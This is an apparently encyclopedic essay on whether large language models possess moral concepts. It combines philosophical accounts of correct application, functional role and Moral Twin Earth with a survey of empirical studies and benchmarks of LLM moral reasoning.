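# Whether language models possess moral concepts: correct application and functional role

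## Having a moral concept and using its word

Moral concepts, such as wrongness, duty and cruelty, are the ones people use to think about how they and others should act. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the words for these concepts fluently. When a user asks whether an act is wrong, a model will usually answer and give reasons. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model has the concept of wrongness or only uses the word. Pock, Ye and Moore suggest that a language model already grasps morality "in concept", and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language". *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, instead proposes a hypothesis of "moral ventriloquism". The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly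 about what it takes to have a moral concept, which philosophers were arguing about long before there were language models.

Someone finds a wallet on a train, with cash and the owner's address inside. An ordinary adult, a psychopath (a person whose personality disorder leaves them with little empathy or remorse), and a language model are each asked whether the finder may keep it. All three answer that keeping the wallet is wrong because the money belongs to someone else. A reader who saw only the answers could not tell who wrote which.

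The three may then act differently. If the adult were the finder, she would feel uneasy about keeping the wallet and would probably post it back. Suppose the psychopath, in the same position, keeps the cash and feels nothing. The user may later ask the model to help write a message telling the owner that nobody found anything, and the model may write it or object. What would show that each of the three has the concept of wrongness?

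### Concepts as parts of thoughts

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. The concept of wrongness, for example, is part of the thoughts that keeping the wallet is wrong, that lying is wrong, and that there is nothing wrong with lying. Having a concept means being able to have thoughts that contain it, which is different from being able to produce its word.

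Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The default view in cognitive science is that it is a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language. Others think it is an ability, so that having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. On a third view, a concept is an abstract meaning that different thinkers can grasp. Someone who thinks concepts are representations will want to examine what is inside a language model, while someone who thinks they are abilities will want to test what it can do. But choosing a view settles little in advance because, as Margolis and Laurence point out, people who prefer one view can usually restate questions about concepts in its terms.

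Whatever concepts are, a standard test counts two of them as different if someone can know that one applies to a thing and still find it news that the other does. *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (Sinclair 2017) gives the example of a lawn. Sinclair already knows that his lawn is green, but it would be news to him that it lies on the route of a proposed bypass, so "green" and "on the route of a proposed bypass" express different concepts even if both are true of the lawn. The test also separates wrongness from illegality and from what most people call wrong, because the finder of the wallet can know that keeping it is illegal and that most people would call it wrong, and still wonder whether it is wrong. Someone who says "wrong" and means only "what most people call wrong" is therefore using a different concept from the ordinary adult, even if the two never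 disagree about a case. The psychopath and the model might each be doing this, because each could have learned the word by tracking how other people use it.

Sinclair identifies moral concepts by starting from an example, the concept English speakers express when they sincerely assert that something is "morally right". Whether a language model can assert anything sincerely is part of the dispute, though nobody doubts that the adult on the train can.

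### Five things the answer might show

The sentence "keeping it is wrong" could be evidence of at least five things about whoever produces it, and people arguing about machines often confuse one with another.

Using a moral word is the least of the abilities involved in having a moral concept. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom imagines a parrot that has learnt to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot responds reliably to red things, as a thermostat does to temperature, but it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or as following from "That's scarlet". Brandom concludes that the parrot lacks the concept of red, even though it gives the right response.

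People can also have a concept without having a word for it. *Conjuring Ethics from Words*, an essay on method in metaethics, gives the examples of a person, a cause and the emotion amae. Beings with no word for any of these could still have the concept, and it could still shape what they think and do. Nonverbal behavior can be evidence that someone has a concept. What people count in a census is evidence of what they take a person to be, and which traffic lights a driver stops for is evidence of what the driver takes to be red. By the same reasoning, a community with no word for "wrong" might show by its apologies and reproaches that it had the concept.

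Making a judgement is a further step beyond using a concept. In the same essay, a woman called Sonya learns that Jasper is in hospital and wonders whether she should bring him flowers. She is already using the concept of what she should do, though she has not yet reached a view. The same is true of a finder who stands on the platform turning the wallet over. A model gives its user a verdict, which is a piece of text stating whether an act is right, wrong or permissible. It is a separate question whether anything in the model underlies that text in the way a judgement underlies the adult's answer.

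The adult judges that keeping the wallet is wrong and also has some inclination to give it back. Philosophers disagree about whether this inclination is part of the moral judgement. Cognitivists, as Sinclair explains, take moral judgements to be beliefs about how things stand morally. Non-cognitivists think a moral judgement involves a motivational state, something like a desire. On that view, a speaker who is wholly indifferent has not made a moral judgement, even if he says the act is wrong. Describing the psychopath in the wallet case as someone who judges the act wrong and does not care therefore assumes that a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, which is the point in dispute.

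Moral responsibility requires still more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. It distinguishes this from moral status, which concerns whether an entity can itself suffer harm or otherwise deserve moral consideration. It also denies that current models have moral competence in a strong sense, which requires the capacity for evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Accepting that denial leaves open whether models have moral concepts. A six-year-old can think it was wrong of her brother to take her bicycle, even though she is too young for a court to hold her responsible for doing the same.

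### When to apply a word, and what follows

The British philosopher Michael Dummett took from Wittgenstein the idea that meaning is use, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*. On this view, to understand a word is to be able to use it correctly. In *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), Dummett argued that correct use requires a speaker to learn both the conditions that justify making a statement and what accepting the statement commits one to.

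The model for this comes from logic. Two rules fix the use of the symbol "&", which means "and". The introduction rule allows anyone who has established both P and Q to write "P & Q". The elimination rule allows anyone who has "P & Q" to conclude P, and also Q. A student who knew only the introduction rule would know when to write the symbol but not what to conclude from it.

Dummett extended the pattern to ordinary expressions. The application conditions of a concept are the circumstances in which it is correct to apply it. Its consequence role is the further inferences, attitudes, intentions and actions that applying it leads to. One of Dummett's examples is the word "valid" as applied to arguments. A badly taught pupil might learn to sort every argument correctly into valid and invalid, as one sorts poems into sonnets and the rest. The pupil would still miss the point of the distinction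 if they didn't see that anyone who accepts a valid argument's premises has grounds to accept its conclusion.

Brandom uses an invented word to argue that someone can apply a word correctly without understanding it. Suppose you have an infallible detector that lights up in front of all and only the things that are "gleeb". You could identify gleeb things without fail, but you still would not know what you were saying about them. Someone can also know what follows from applying a word without knowing when it applies. A recruit may know that soldiers who are AWOL are liable to arrest, but he does not understand the charge unless he knows that being AWOL means being absent without leave.

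Brandom also argues that application conditions alone cannot fix what a claim means. He compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel", and stipulates a use of "foresee" on which a speaker is entitled to assert one exactly when entitled to assert the other. The two sentences then share their application conditions, but they differ in meaning because they have different consequences. "If I will write the book, then I will write the book" is always true, while "if I foresee that I will write the book, then I will write the book" can be false, since a bus may hit the speaker first.

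An infallible detector for "wrong" instead of "gleeb" would light up over the kept wallet, the broken promise and the cruel joke. If its owner had nothing else to go on, it would be hard to say what they had learned from the light. By contrast, when the adult on the train discovers that keeping the wallet is wrong, she concludes that the finder owes the wallet's owner the money and would be open to blame for keeping it. She would feel guilty in the finder's place, and she intends to return the wallet or advises a friend to.

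In philosophy, a thought's functional role is the whole pattern of its causes and effects in a mind or system. Sinclair quotes Ned Block's description of this role as "mediating between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs". Conceptual role semantics, the theory that functional role fixes the content of a concept, is therefore compatible with an interest in correct application, because responding to the right cases is half of the role. The disagreement is over which parts of the role a thinker must have to possess the concept. One could hold that sorting cases correctly is enough, that the thinker must also draw the right inferences, or that some effect on feeling and motivation is needed as well.

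Brandom requires both halves and calls theories that use only one "one-sided". But most of the consequences in the chapter are further claims that a speaker is committed to, so they don't settle whether the psychopath in the wallet case fully grasps "wrong". He may well infer that the owner is entitled to the money and that other people will blame whoever keeps it. If anything is missing from his grasp of the word, it is that he feels no guilt and forms no corresponding intention, and neither of these is a failure of inference.

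Neither correct application nor functional role has to be perfect. Brandom remarks that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does, so grasp comes in degrees. Sinclair requires only a general disposition, which other factors may override on a given day. An adult who keeps a lost wallet once, during a bad month, still has the concept of wrongness. Any fair test of a language model has to allow for partial understanding and occasional lapses too.

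### Thin and thick concepts

The two halves are not equally important in every moral concept. Philosophers call concepts such as wrong, good and ought thin, and concepts such as cruel, generous and selfish thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* distinguishes them by how much non-evaluative description comes with the evaluation. Calling an act selfish evaluates it and also says that the agent put herself ahead of others to some significant degree, while calling it bad says almost nothing about what kind of act it was. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, described the application of such concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". On this picture, thin concepts only guide action, though moral realists would object that which acts are wrong also depends on how the world is.

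An examiner testing whether a speaker applies "selfish" correctly can check some of the facts that determine whether an act was selfish. The word "wrong" has no comparable descriptive content, so the examiner has to take the correct answers from a moral theory or from what most people say.

People who reject the sexual morality behind the thick word "lewd" can often tell quite accurately which displays others would call lewd, without condemning any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can mark this neutral use with scare quotes or a tone of voice. Accurate use of a thick word is therefore weak evidence that the speaker shares the evaluation. Without its evaluation, however, "wrong" conveys very little beyond the fact that other people apply it to certain acts. This makes it a harder and more revealing test, which is why the three speakers in the wallet case say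 "wrong" rather than "dishonest" or "greedy".

### How a language model comes to say "wrong"

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages in making a chatbot. In pretraining, a neural network is trained on text, often trillions of words, to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give a high probability to "be". Each error leads to small adjustments in the numerical weights that connect the network's units. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on examples of good conversation and then on human rankings of its answers, to make its answers more helpful, honest and harmless. Some also write principles and train the model to assess its own answers against them. The result is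 a trained character, the fairly stable assistant personality that users meet.

The model's sentence about the wallet thus has two likely sources. The pretraining text contains a vast amount of human moral talk, no doubt including many stories about lost wallets, and posttraining then favours answers that people find acceptable. A network that learns to predict text may also acquire other abilities, such as translation, and only study of the finished model can show which. Millière and Buckner therefore call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model cannot have a concept because it only predicts words. Anyone who reasons this way leaves out posttraining and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does.

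It is no safer to infer from good answers that a model really grasps a concept. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance on a task from the underlying competence. A model may do well because the test items, or similar ones, were in its training data, or because some superficial feature of the wording correlates with the right answer. It may also do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner recommend running carefully controlled experiments with new material and studying the internal mechanisms that produce the answers.

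For moral concepts, that leaves three questions. Is applying "wrong" to the right cases enough for a speaker to have the concept of wrongness, or must the judgement also have a consequence role, and if so, must that role include motivation? To what extent do experiments find correct application and a consequence role in language models? When a model says that keeping the wallet is wrong, should its users judge that statement by whether it is correct, or by the model's downstream dispositions, its tendencies to infer, advise and act in certain ways because of that verdict?

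## Correct application as the test

The simplest answer to the question about the three speakers on the train is that anyone who can tell wrong acts from others has the concept of wrongness. On a crude version of this view, someone who had memorised a list of acts that people call wrong would have the concept. On the strong version, the speaker must be able to sort acts that nobody has mentioned to her before, and must sort them by what makes them wrong. For example, she calls it wrong to keep the wallet because the money belongs to someone else, and she would change her verdict if she learned that the owner had left it on the seat as a gift. She has learned more than a list if she can do the same with cruelty, broken promises and kinds of cheating that appeared after she learned the word "wrong".

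Translators already rely on something like this test. Baker, in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*, imagines a community that calls everything green "red" and everything red "green". Their word "red" means green, and nobody would conclude instead that they have odd opinions about colours. Baker's general rule is that, other things being equal, a translator should give two words the same meaning only if competent speakers apply them to roughly the same things.

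Similarly, the philosophers Laura and François Schroeter, whom Sinclair quotes, expect anyone who grasps a concept that refers to a property in the world to show some sensitivity to that property. If wrongness is a real feature of acts, a thinker whose use of "wrong" never varied with any feature of acts would hardly seem to be thinking about wrongness.

### What ties the word to the acts

Defenders of the test need to explain what makes it correct to apply "wrong" to some acts and not to others. A definition would explain this, but in 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "good", at least, cannot be defined. Suppose someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire". A competent speaker can still ask whether what we desire to desire is good, so the definition has not captured what the word means. Moore thought the same kind of question could be asked about any other definition.

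Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, explains how later work on reference offered a way round this argument. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and a competent speaker can wonder whether water is H2O, yet being water is being H2O. According to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a word like "water" refers to a substance because samples of it have shaped how people use the word, even if those people have false beliefs about it. Putnam illustrated this with Twin Earth, a planet much like ours where the clear liquid in the seas has a different chemical structure, XYZ. The inhabitants would describe what they call "water" as we do, but their word refers to XYZ.

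The Cornell realists, a group that includes Richard Boyd and David Brink, applied this idea to moral terms in the 1980s. They think moral properties are natural properties, part of the world that science investigates. In a passage quoted in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996), Boyd proposes that a term refers to a kind of thing when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include rough procedures for recognising instances, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. Brink suggests that "good" refers to a property related to what keeps human beings alive and flourishing. Horgan and Timmons combine these proposals into the theory that a moral term refers to the one natural property that causally regulates how human beings use it.

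Sayre-McCord sets out several attractions of the theory. It allows two people with very different moral beliefs to be talking about the same property, and one person to keep talking about the same property as their views change over a lifetime. It also explains why two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other respect, since on this view the moral property is itself a natural one. One risk is that "good" could refer to nothing if no single natural kind regulates its use, just as "phlogiston", the name of a substance chemists once believed in, turned out to refer to nothing.

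This theory is about what a word refers to, and it requires little of any one speaker. People can be badly wrong about water and still refer to it. If Boyd is right, some natural property regulates how people use the word "wrong", and a language model learned the word from their writing. The model's word would then plausibly refer to the same property, even if the model handled hard cases poorly. But a telegraph operator who relays a message in a language he cannot read also sends words that refer to things, and he need not have any of the concepts they express. So if correct application is to test whether a speaker has a concept, the test must require something of the speaker beyond using words that refer.

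### Error and deference

Requiring every speaker to apply a word correctly would be too strict a test for having the concept. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) imagines a patient with many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it stiffens the joints. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. It is natural to say that the doctor corrected his false belief about arthritis. If so, the patient already had the concept when he was misapplying the word.

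Burge then changes only the patient's community. His body, his experiences and the words he hears are the same as before, but the doctors and dictionaries around him also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. When this patient says he has arthritis in his thigh, he is using the word as everyone else does. Burge concludes that he is not thinking about arthritis, because in his community the word does not mean arthritis.

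The patient applies the word to the same ailments in both situations, yet he has a different concept in each. A complete record of how a speaker sorts cases would therefore not settle which concept he has. That also depends on what practice he belongs to and whose corrections he accepts.

A child who says her brother was wrong to drop a plate by accident, and who takes it back when her mother explains why accidents are different, is much like Burge's patient. But nobody has quite the authority over "wrong" that the doctor has over "arthritis". An early abolitionist who called slavery wrong, while her neighbours and the courts denied it, was not misusing English, and she would have been mistaken to give way. So a speaker can have the concept of wrongness without matching her community's verdicts or deferring to them.

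Disagreement between experts raises the same problem. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam's account of a dispute with a colleague, whom they identify as the political philosopher Robert Nozick. The colleague held that all government spending on welfare is morally impermissible, and Putnam thought that this view rested on counterintuitive premises. Both had thought hard about the question and knew the relevant facts. At least one of them must have been wrong, but it would be absurd to conclude that he lacked the concept of moral permissibility.

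Defenders of the test can weaken it to require only that a competent speaker get most easy cases right and be open to correction on the rest. Sayre-McCord similarly concedes that the more a speaker resists changing her view of what counts as water in the face of evidence, the more reason there is to suspect that she means something else by "water." Putnam and Nozick would pass this weaker test, since both would presumably condemn torturing a child for fun.

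### The missionary and the cannibals

In 1952 the British philosopher R. M. Hare described a case, retold by Baker, in which two groups apply moral words differently even to easy examples. A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals and begins translating their language, which by coincidence has words that sound like "good" and "bad". The missionary calls it good to be humble and helpful and to forgive one's enemies, but the cannibals call all of this "bad". They call it "good" to enslave rivals, dominate others and collect many skulls.

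If the missionary followed the rule that worked for "red" and "green", he would translate the cannibals' "good" as "bad". But he notices that they use "good" when they recommend things, choose them and reward people for them, and use "bad" for the opposite. If they praise a successful act of treachery as "good" and he calls it bad, he and they seem to disagree about it. If their word meant "bad", they would agree, and the difference in language would only hide their agreement.

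The argument depends on the difference between real and verbal disagreement, which Baker illustrates with an American and a Briton who argue about whether there are chips on a plate. Both may be right, because they use "chips" for different foods. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (Merli 2002) summarises Hare's reasoning that people can really disagree only if they mean the same thing by their words. If "good" meant whatever a group's standards picked out, groups with sufficiently different standards could not disagree about what is good. They can, so Hare concluded that the word's evaluative meaning is more basic than its descriptive meaning.

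If Hare's example works, it shows that people can share a moral concept while sorting acts in nearly opposite ways. But it relies on an extreme contrast, and a Cornell realist could reply that it does not specify what regulates the islanders' use of "good". In the early 1990s Horgan and Timmons devised an example that specifies this.

### Moral Twin Earth

Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants speak a language that sounds like English, and they use "right" and "wrong" much as people on Earth do, to evaluate acts, recommend or discourage them, and praise and blame. The only relevant difference is which property regulates their use of these words. On Earth, let us suppose, it is C, a property of the kind that consequentialists care about, such as producing the most happiness overall. On Moral Twin Earth it is D, a property of the kind that deontologists care about,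 such as conforming to certain duties and prohibitions.

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. The push would produce the most happiness overall, so it has C, but it would break the prohibition on killing, so it lacks D. A speaker from Earth says, "Pushing him is right," and a speaker from Moral Twin Earth says, "Pushing him is not right."

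According to the causal theory, the first speaker uses "right" to refer to C, and the second uses it to refer to D. The first has in effect said that the push has C, and the second that it lacks D, and both are correct. They are then in the same position as the American and the Briton with the chips, and a good interpreter could end the argument by pointing out that they use one sound for two properties.

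According to Horgan and Timmons, most people who consider the case do not think that this would end the disagreement. The two speakers still seem to disagree about whether to push the man and whether to blame someone who did. Horgan and Timmons write that the differences "involve belief and theory, not meaning" (quoted in Dowell 2014, *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*). If that is right, the two communities share a concept of rightness even though different properties regulate their use of it, and the causal theory is false.

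Horgan and Timmons (1996) make a similar argument by imagining that humans and Martians meet, learn each other's languages and trade. The two species would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. A theory that rules this out builds human moral standards into the meaning of "right", which Horgan and Timmons call chauvinistic.

In Putnam's original case, two people who are alike internally have different thoughts about water because their surroundings differ. In the moral case, changing the twins' surroundings seems to leave their thoughts about rightness the same. Sinclair draws the stronger conclusion that what they share must be a functional role inside the head, and he uses the case to rule out four of the eight versions of conceptual role semantics he considers.

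### How realists reply

Realists have two standard replies, as *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* notes. They can change their theory of moral language so that it implies that the twins disagree, or explain away the intuition that the twins do.

Sayre-McCord agrees that moral terms work much like "water", but he thinks moral theory, rather than science, should determine which acts belong to the same moral kind, because people revise their views about what is right by doing moral theory. Two people then mean the same by "right" if the same moral kind regulates their use of the word in the appropriate way, even if a scientist would see nothing in common between the acts each of them responds to. The speakers from Earth and Moral Twin Earth could both be responding, imperfectly, to one moral kind, in which case at least one of them is mistaken about the push. This preserves their disagreement,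 but it makes application harder to use as a test, because an examiner would need to know which moral theory is correct before deciding whether two speakers share a concept.

Merli also ties reference to the moral theory that an idealised inquiry would end in. He doubts that two communities with such similar practices would reach different theories, because the considerations that move the twins are already familiar in moral argument on Earth. If the theories did differ, thinkers on Earth at the end of inquiry would have examined the twins' theory and rejected it. Merli argues that these thinkers would also deny that the twins meant the same by "right", and that less informed people today should defer to them and discard the intuition that they did. He suggests that Hare's insight may apply to a different judgement, the last "ought" before action. Two people could then disagree about whether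 to push the man even if their words for moral rightness referred to different properties.

Dowell rejects the intuition as evidence. She argues that a theory of meaning for English is an empirical theory, and that its proper evidence is how competent speakers use English words. Moral Twin Earth relies instead on their opinion about how to translate a language that nobody speaks. That opinion could be evidence only if learning the English word "right" involved an implicit grasp of what determines its reference in every possible setting. Dowell thinks this is far too much to expect of people learning a language. If she is right, the intuition is not evidence for or against the causal theory or any other theory of moral terms. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, also holds that the Moral Twin Earth argument fails, although he rejects the causal version of realism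 on other grounds.

The causal theory also faces a version of the problem with only one speaker. Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, imagines you waking up in hospital after a spaceship crash. A nurse says that you come from C-Earth, where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and that the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement. Pushing the man off the bridge still seems wrong to you, and it is hard to believe that the news about your home planet settles that it is right. Dowell's objection has less force here because you are thinking about what is right in your own terms, with nothing to translate, though she could still ask why a reaction to such a strange case should count as evidence about ordinary words.

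Sayre-McCord and Merli require a competent speaker's use of a moral term to respond to the right kind of thing, but they allow that she may respond badly, and her verdicts need not match anyone else's. Their opponents, who start from the role of "wrong" in thought, still have to say what would make a particular verdict correct. Horgan and Timmons consider defining moral terms by truisms that everybody accepts, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong, or that an act that is right for one person is right for anyone similar in similar circumstances. Many incompatible moral theories are consistent with all of these truisms, so the truisms do not settle which acts are wrong.

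### A sorter that does nothing else

Sorting acts very well might be enough for having the concept of wrongness, even if it isn't necessary. To test this, imagine a machine that takes cards describing acts and drops each one into a tray marked "wrong" or "not wrong". People disagree about hard cases, so suppose that each card lands where most careful people would put it after thinking the case over, even when nobody has described the act before. The machine does nothing else, and no verdict affects how it handles later cards.

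Someone who trusted such a machine could learn from it that an act was wrong, much as one can learn the temperature from a thermometer. But if a technician swapped the labels on the trays, the machine would go on dropping cards exactly as before. The left-hand tray was the "wrong" tray only because the people who read the label blamed, forbade or avoided the acts on the cards in it. The missionary could work out what the cannibals meant by "good" from what they did with the word, but the machine does nothing comparable from which a translator could work out what its labels mean.

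More than one concept also fits the machine's record. If careful people are always right, the machine sorts acts by whether they are wrong, but it also sorts them by whether most careful people would call them wrong. The abolitionist relied on the difference between being wrong and being called wrong by most people, which the machine's output, by design, never separates. If anything, the second description fits better, since the machine will reproduce any mistakes careful people make.

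Suppose engineers on Moral Twin Earth also build a machine to match the verdicts there. When both machines receive a card about the man on the bridge, one puts it in "wrong" and the other in "not wrong". It seems more natural to say that the machines sort cards by different principles than that they disagree, just as one machine might sort coins by weight and another by diameter. The human speakers seemed to disagree because Horgan and Timmons had stipulated that they use "right" to recommend acts and to direct praise and blame. Without that stipulation, the intuition that the two sides share a concept largely disappears.

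Sinclair gives a more general reason for denying that the machine has the concept. He argues that nobody could have the concept of grass without being disposed to draw any rational inferences from thoughts about grass. Few realists would object, because theories that include a causal link to the world usually include some inner role as well. Sinclair counts Cornell realism among these mixed theories. Someone who holds that a concept is just an ability to sort things could still insist that the machine has some concept, but would have trouble explaining why it should be the concept of wrongness.

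### Sorting for the right reasons

The strong version of the test already excludes some accurate sorters, because it requires the speaker to sort acts by what makes them wrong. Suppose a machine has learned to put a card into the "wrong" tray whenever the description contains words like "secretly" or "stole". It might do well on a thousand cards and then classify secretly paying off a friend's debt as wrong. Defenders of the test add the requirement to rule out success that depends on a clue that merely tends to accompany wrongdoing. Sayre-McCord makes a similar demand of the causal theory. He assumes that the appropriate kind of causal regulation should leave a speaker's use of a term responsive to new information about the kind it refers to.

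To have the concept of wrongness, a speaker must base her verdicts on the features that she herself takes to make an act wrong. These need not be the features that really make acts wrong. Consequentialists and deontologists disagree about what those features are, so one side or the other is sorting acts by the wrong features, yet both plainly have the concept. If the speaker judges that taking some money is wrong, for example, she has to treat the fact that it belongs to someone else as a reason for her verdict. The requirement therefore concerns how her verdict relates to her other thoughts.

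The test now includes a good part of functional role. If her reason for the verdict is the owner's claim to the money, she should withdraw the verdict on learning that the wallet was a gift. She should also reach the same verdict about a lost umbrella, or find a relevant difference between the two cases. If a principle she endorses gives an answer she cannot accept in some case, she should give up either the principle or her verdict on that case. Her verdict affects what she goes on to believe, so it has a consequence role, though a small one, which the machine with two trays lacks.

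But all these effects are on belief. Cornell realists accept this, since they typically hold that a moral judgement need not motivate anyone. The psychopath on the train could withdraw his verdict when he hears about the gift, extend it to the umbrella, revise his principles under questioning, and still keep the cash.

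## How well language models apply moral words

At first, researchers tested models' moral judgement by checking their verdicts. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that gave short judgements on everyday acts and captured common moral intuitions fairly well. A year later Albrecht and colleagues found that models could outscore people on ethics datasets while making moral mistakes that people rarely make. The team could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing anything morally important. Those models are long out of date, but the findings raised a possibility that later researchers have had to address, that a model might match most people's verdicts without sorting acts by what makes them wrong.

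*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The program would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and its success would not show that it could do mathematics.

### Why verdicts are not enough

Most studies still measured verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared the model's answers with a reference, such as the votes of crowd workers or the opinions of experts.

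Their main objection is that reasonable people disagree about most moral questions of any complexity, so there is no agreed answer for a model to match. Pooling many people's answers does not solve this, because the majority's answers can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people discuss the wallet. Anna thinks the owner has not abandoned it and that keeping unabandoned property is always wrong, so she concludes that keeping the wallet is wrong. Ben agrees about the owner but rejects the principle. Carla accepts the principle but thinks the owner has abandoned the wallet. Neither Ben nor Carla thinks keeping it is wrong. A majority accepts each of Anna's premises, but a majority also rejects her conclusion, so a model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

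Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are ones a reasonable person might make. They accept that extreme cases have right answers, so a model's verdict on torturing a child for fun is still some evidence of how well it applies moral words.

Of the surveyed papers, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts depended on those justifications. A model could reach the verdict "wrong" by some other process and then produce the kind of argument people usually give for it.

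In a paper in *Nature* (2026), Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues apply the distinction between performance and competence to morality. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, explains that a model is morally competent only if it bases appropriate answers on morally relevant considerations. This is close to what the strong version of the application test requires. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling competence from imitation the facsimile problem. Models have in effect memorised experts' moral test questions and the commentary on them, so a good answer may be only a copy of good moral reasoning.

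They propose adversarial tests, designed to detect imitation, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence that a model's answers depend on the right considerations. An adversarial question has to be new, and it should push the model towards the answer that imitation would produce. One of their examples is a case of artificial insemination that results in complicated family relationships. A model that judged by resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest.

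An examiner could test a model's competence by varying many details of one case and seeing which of them change the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The examiner should also vary the format, because in one study that Haas and colleagues cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick from multiple choices or reply briefly in their own words.

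May does not believe that current models are morally competent. The paper's argument supports the weaker conclusion that existing tests could not show whether they are.

### Finding what matters in a story

Most published test cases make the moral issue easy to identify. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, describes the act with a word like "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking what the character should do. The card-sorting machine that reacted to the word "stole" could do well on such cases. Kilov and colleagues therefore tested models on published cases and then on messier ones.

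In the first experiment, six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3) and a group of people without philosophical training read 12 published cases. Each had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information that would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any task, and four did better at listing relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest advantage at listing features, with an estimated log-odds of 0.33, meaning an assessor would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time.

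For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 everyday narratives from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now did significantly worse than the untrained people at listing relevant features. Its estimate of −0.35 means an assessor would prefer its list to a person's about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did worse, while the other three models did about as well as people. No model differed significantly from the human group in giving reasons for the features or in drawing a conclusion from them. Professional philosophers, who took part only in this experiment, did no better than other people on any task.

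Twelve cases is a small sample, and the human answers were better than typical ones because the researchers picked the best answer to each case. Unlike the published cases, the new ones could not have been in the models' training data and contained distracting material, so either difference could explain the drop. All six models have since had several generations of successors.

### Reasoning marked against a rubric

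*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues 2025) is a larger test that scores a model's moral reasoning rather than its conclusion. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to decide by itself what to do. A team of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria per dilemma for what a good analysis should include or avoid, and weighted them by importance. Another language model checks which criteria each analysis meets.

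To check that the criteria did not favour one side, experts wrote good analyses of 30 dilemmas, some arguing for one conclusion and some for another. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

Chiu and colleagues mainly graded thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. (For closed models these are often only summaries.) Averaged over the paper's results for 14 individual models, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about logical process, which concern how an analysis weighs one consideration against another. The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%. On logical process, Qwen3-235B scored highest at 65%, while GPT-5 scored 52%, Claude Opus 4.1 43% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27%. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini missed that pupils who rely on a tutor may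 think less for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. Overall scores on the benchmark barely correlated with scores on mathematics and coding tests.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores underrate the models. The experts had listed criteria, while the models had written open-ended analyses, and nobody fits every relevant consideration into a single analysis. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to list criteria too. On 100 of the dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89% of what the experts had included, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary analyses scored 68 to 72.

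Points found only in the models' lists also outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by more than two to one. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some readers may not count such advice as a moral consideration.

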